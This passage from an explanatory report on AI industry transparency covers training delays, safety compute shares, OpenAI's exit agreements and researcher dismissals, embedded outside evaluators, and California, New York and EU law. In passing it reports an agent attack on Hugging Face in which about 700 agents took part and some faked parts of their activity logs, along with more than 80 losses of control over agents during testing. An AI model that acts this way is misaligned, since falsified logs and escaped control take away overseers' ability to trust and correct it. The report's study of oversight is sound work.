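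A company that cared only about money might have done the same, since a second break-in could have led to ruinous lawsuits. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were "a good first step", but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI's decision in late September to withhold a new model is more informative. The Los Angeles Times reported that the model had done poorly in safety evaluations. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, so OpenAI held back a product just as a competitor launched one. The newspaper also linked the delay to OpenAI's share offering to safety risks, though investors' weak interest in its latest funding round is at least as good an explanation.

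On November 30, eleven days after listing, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. It would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's computing commitments also continue during a delay.

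There are reasons not to make too much of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. If this was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it before it had any public shareholders. According to the filing, the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Those weights are among the company's most valuable property, so the delay partly served its owners. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can easily check when training begins.

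Anthropic's existing products were not affected. The company had released two new models ten days before the listing, though it was holding back some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improved. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes does not.

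The delay may be expensive and still do little for safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is plausible, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals are not waiting. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

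Repeated delays could have more effect. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require delayed it by 126 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

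When Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, Anews reported. Unlike the promises in the scaling policy, this one does not depend on what competitors do. It also has no threshold or test, so it would be difficult to show that the company had broken it.

### What the share price can tell us

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, from $91.88 to $106.45. Press accounts differ on whether the company's caution helped. *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, said that Amodei's safety plans had eased some investors' worries. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated alert, listed the delay as bad news for the shares and gave other reasons for the rise.

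The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track the indexes have to buy the shares as a result, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also mentions speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement on encryption. The shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

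A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to see the effect of the delay. If it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and investors discounted them at 10% a year, the shares should lose about

10% × 6/52 ≈ 1.2%,

or $1.06 each. The loss would be larger if customers left for a rival in the meantime. But the shares had fallen as low as $73.85 on November 25 and closed at $121.04 on December 3, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Nobody could pick out a dollar in swings of that size. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) adds that investors are still working out how to value the company at all.

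The price might have risen further without the delay, so the rise does not show that investors approved of it, or even that they did not mind it. Learning how investors react to caution would require many such announcements, at several companies and on quieter days.

### How much goes to safety

Spending on safety is harder to fake than a promise, but few figures are available. The best is still Anthropic's figure of 6% of research computing power used for safety work in one week of July 2026, which depends on what the company counts as safety work.

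It does allow a rough estimate of what more safety research would cost in a race. If Anthropic doubled the share to 12%, its other research would have 88% of the computing power instead of 94%, a cut of about 6.4%. Suppose that the computing power available for research triples every year. The other research would then reach any given level of computing power later by

ln(94/88) / ln 3 ≈ 0.06 years,

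or about 22 days. The lag would not grow from year to year as long as the share stayed at 12%. Three weeks is about half of the delay that Anthropic has just accepted, so competition alone does not obviously prevent it from doing twice as much. The calculation ignores staff, though, and good safety researchers may be scarcer than chips.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The promise covered four years, and the amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received the promised share.

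OpenAI has also reportedly moved its safety team under its research organisation. This could help safety researchers find problems earlier, because they would work beside the people training the models. But their managers would also be responsible for how quickly the models improve, which would give them a reason to favour speed in a dispute over computing power or a launch date.

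## Disclosure that owners do not control: staff, outside evaluators and the law

The public learned from former OpenAI staff, rather than from the company, that its team for controlling superintelligent AI had been short of computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he left in May 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Employees, evaluators working inside a company and government investigators can all reveal information that its owners would rather keep private. But the company employs the staff, usually chooses the evaluators and lobbies the legislators.

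### How equity can silence staff

Many employees of AI developers own equity in the company, which gives them a mild reason to keep bad news to themselves. Suppose a former employee has $2 million of vested (already earned) equity, and a public warning from them would lower the company's value by 1%. Speaking out would cost them $20,000, which someone with a serious worry might accept, but under OpenAI's old exit agreements it could have cost them the whole $2 million.

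In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms of OpenAI's agreement with departing employees, and Willison (2024) quoted the main passage. The agreement barred them for life from criticising OpenAI, and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

The ban on mentioning the agreement also meant that outsiders could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent had no complaints, or had complaints and had signed. Investors face a similar problem when a company publishes no test results, because it may have none or may be hiding them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company.

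According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents giving the company broad powers over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. A threat can work even if the company never carries it out, because an employee with $2 million at stake cannot know that the company is bluffing.

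OpenAI reversed course within a week. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). That August, Altman said the company had removed the clauses so that staff would feel comfortable raising concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Competition for researchers probably contributed to the change, since few would want to join a company known for such terms.

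### The dismissal of three researchers

By 2026, some OpenAI employees were criticising the company in public. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, posted that he was unhappy with much of what it did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues who worked on alignment, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

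Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

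OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company denies the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, without saying what else the three had done.

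Outsiders cannot check either account. An employer can have good reasons not to publish accusations against individuals, and a company with valuable secrets needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. Information can also leak from the organisations that receive it. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But OpenAI dismissed three people central to its work with outside safety groups at about the same time, and Korbak says the company never told even him what he had done wrong.

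Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful. If they don't know which conversation got Korbak fired, it is safest for them to have fewer. The three researchers raised this fear in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR in November.

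### Evaluators inside the companies

For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let METR staff and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work from its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The outside evaluators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

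But the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the investigators had agreed to cover only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The activity began on May 7, so they examined 18 of the 68 days through July 13. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A company has less need for a veto over a report if it can set the report's scope in advance.

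In September, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Anthropic gave such access to six METR employees in October. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Apollo, which has published the most detail.

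| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits on access | No customer data or legally privileged material, and normally no model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI can also limit access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
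| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Veto or delay | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay, but cannot demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable |

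The terms for METR come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. The terms for Apollo are in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the limits on Apollo's access are in The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

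Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

That is still better than a hidden omission, since readers at least learn that something is missing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR has a similar right at Anthropic and can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

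OpenAI's other three evaluators have narrower jobs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training and publish what it finds. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire's role is closer to advising the company than inspecting it.

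Evaluators may also soften their findings to avoid losing income. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford to lose a client. OpenAI is providing Apollo with tools and computing power, but it is less clear whether OpenAI also pays its four evaluators.

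Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company for access. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their visits. The comparison also makes METR's team sound larger than it is. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will struggle even to read everything an AI developer produces.

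Most of Anthropic's evaluators have weaker rights than METR. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Its review therefore gives readers less assurance than one on METR's terms, even though both organisations are independent.

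### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and requires the most from those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that these large developers must publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, limitations and safety assessment results. Most leading developers already published such documents voluntarily, but the law now requires them to continue. In 2025, Google published a model card three weeks after releasing the model, a delay that would now probably break the law.

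Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law, though officials can share incident reports with the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

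The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Bad publicity would probably deter a company of that size more than the fine would.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version that covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training a model. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

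The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models normally apply above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Developers of these models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, but most of this information goes to regulators.

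| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine in August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful |
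| What they must publish | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Safety framework and model reports | A summary of training data; a voluntary code adds summaries of safety documents in some cases |
| What goes only to officials | Critical incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents and technical documentation |
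| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Specific protection for some safety staff | The state's general whistleblower law | The EU's general whistleblower rules |

Three per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be about $2 billion. The EU can therefore threaten a far larger fine than either state, although its law makes less safety information public.

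### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Employees who face retaliation can sue and recover their legal costs if they win, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Developers must also provide an anonymous channel for concerns, send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern, and give directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The summaries could help a board committee like OpenAI's, which depends on what staff report.

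Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments restricted who qualifies for protection under SB 53. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection. A contractor who reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off during those 133 million conversations would therefore not have been protected.

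The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed may well have held jobs that SB 53 covers, but the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, and METR is none of these. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, SB 53 probably would not help him, but it might if the real reason was the warnings he gave his managers. A court would have to decide why OpenAI dismissed him, which the two sides dispute publicly.

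### Enforcement so far

The attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of SB 53's incident rules, and a state official told legislators at an August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it happens outside a test. It therefore did not cover this break-in, which began during a test and physically hurt nobody. Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

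California has few ways to find out whether developers are complying with SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law contained no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 1047, a stricter bill that OpenAI opposed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

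California has relied on older laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16, accusing it of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and misleading the public about safety. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has cooperated and published detailed reports, and that the state has singled it out over a problem every major developer has found.

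The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and the defendants include both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, these two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. It could find many more violations if it counted each misled user. California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more than the penalties.

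The lawsuit has already produced some disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned this because a state investigated. Representative Casar had asked Anthropic for a similar count without success. In August, 15 states had also demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

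The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating too. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models. Because the FTC can demand internal documents, it can compare what a company knew with what it told the public, a comparison that isn't possible with either transparency index.

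### Could Congress override the states?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute has overridden the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous and to consider withholding funds (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts. Before the order, the Senate had rejected a broad ban on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026).

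The most developed federal proposal, a draft bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems. But it would also require large developers to publish safety plans, hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Outsiders might learn more than they do under SB 53 if Congress passed the whole draft, but they would probably learn less if it kept the limits on states and dropped the audits.

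Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) expect that states may still move faster. In September, California's legislature passed a measure to create a framework for independent organisations to test frontier models before release (Albergotti, *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, 2026).

### Will companies just write less?

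One objection to mandatory disclosure is that companies will produce formulaic documents. SB 53 leaves some room for this because it sets no particular standards for developers' safety work and mostly requires them to explain their own. A developer could comply with pages of general statements, like the risk warnings in a share prospectus.

Requiring specific facts would make this harder, but companies would resist giving away secrets. xAI has sued over a separate California law on training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The trade-secrets argument is much weaker for a count of incidents or a list of the safety tests a company has run, because a competitor would learn little from either about how to build a better model.

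The threat of liability could also make companies promise less, as it does in share prospectuses. California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's public promises about safety as evidence of deception, and the FTC acts against misleading statements. SB 53 goes further by making large developers liable for breaking their own frameworks.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its strict promise to pause, but the law may have had nothing to do with the change. The company gave other reasons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already weakened their promises in early 2025, before the law passed. Anthropic added reporting commitments in the same revision, which a company would not do if it mainly feared being sued over what it wrote.

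Anthropic publicly disclosed the false police tip in October, after the FTC's inquiry began in the summer, so the inquiry has not kept companies entirely quiet either. The company may have expected investigators to find the incident anyway, in which case the inquiry encouraged disclosure. A duty to publish also gives companies a reason to disclose, because leaving out required information is itself a violation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but say California still needs to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

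Keeping incident reports confidential could make developers more candid with officials, because injured people and competitors cannot read them. But the public then has to trust officials to act on what they learn. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents without naming the companies. The summary may contain very little if events like the attack on Hugging Face remain below the reporting threshold.
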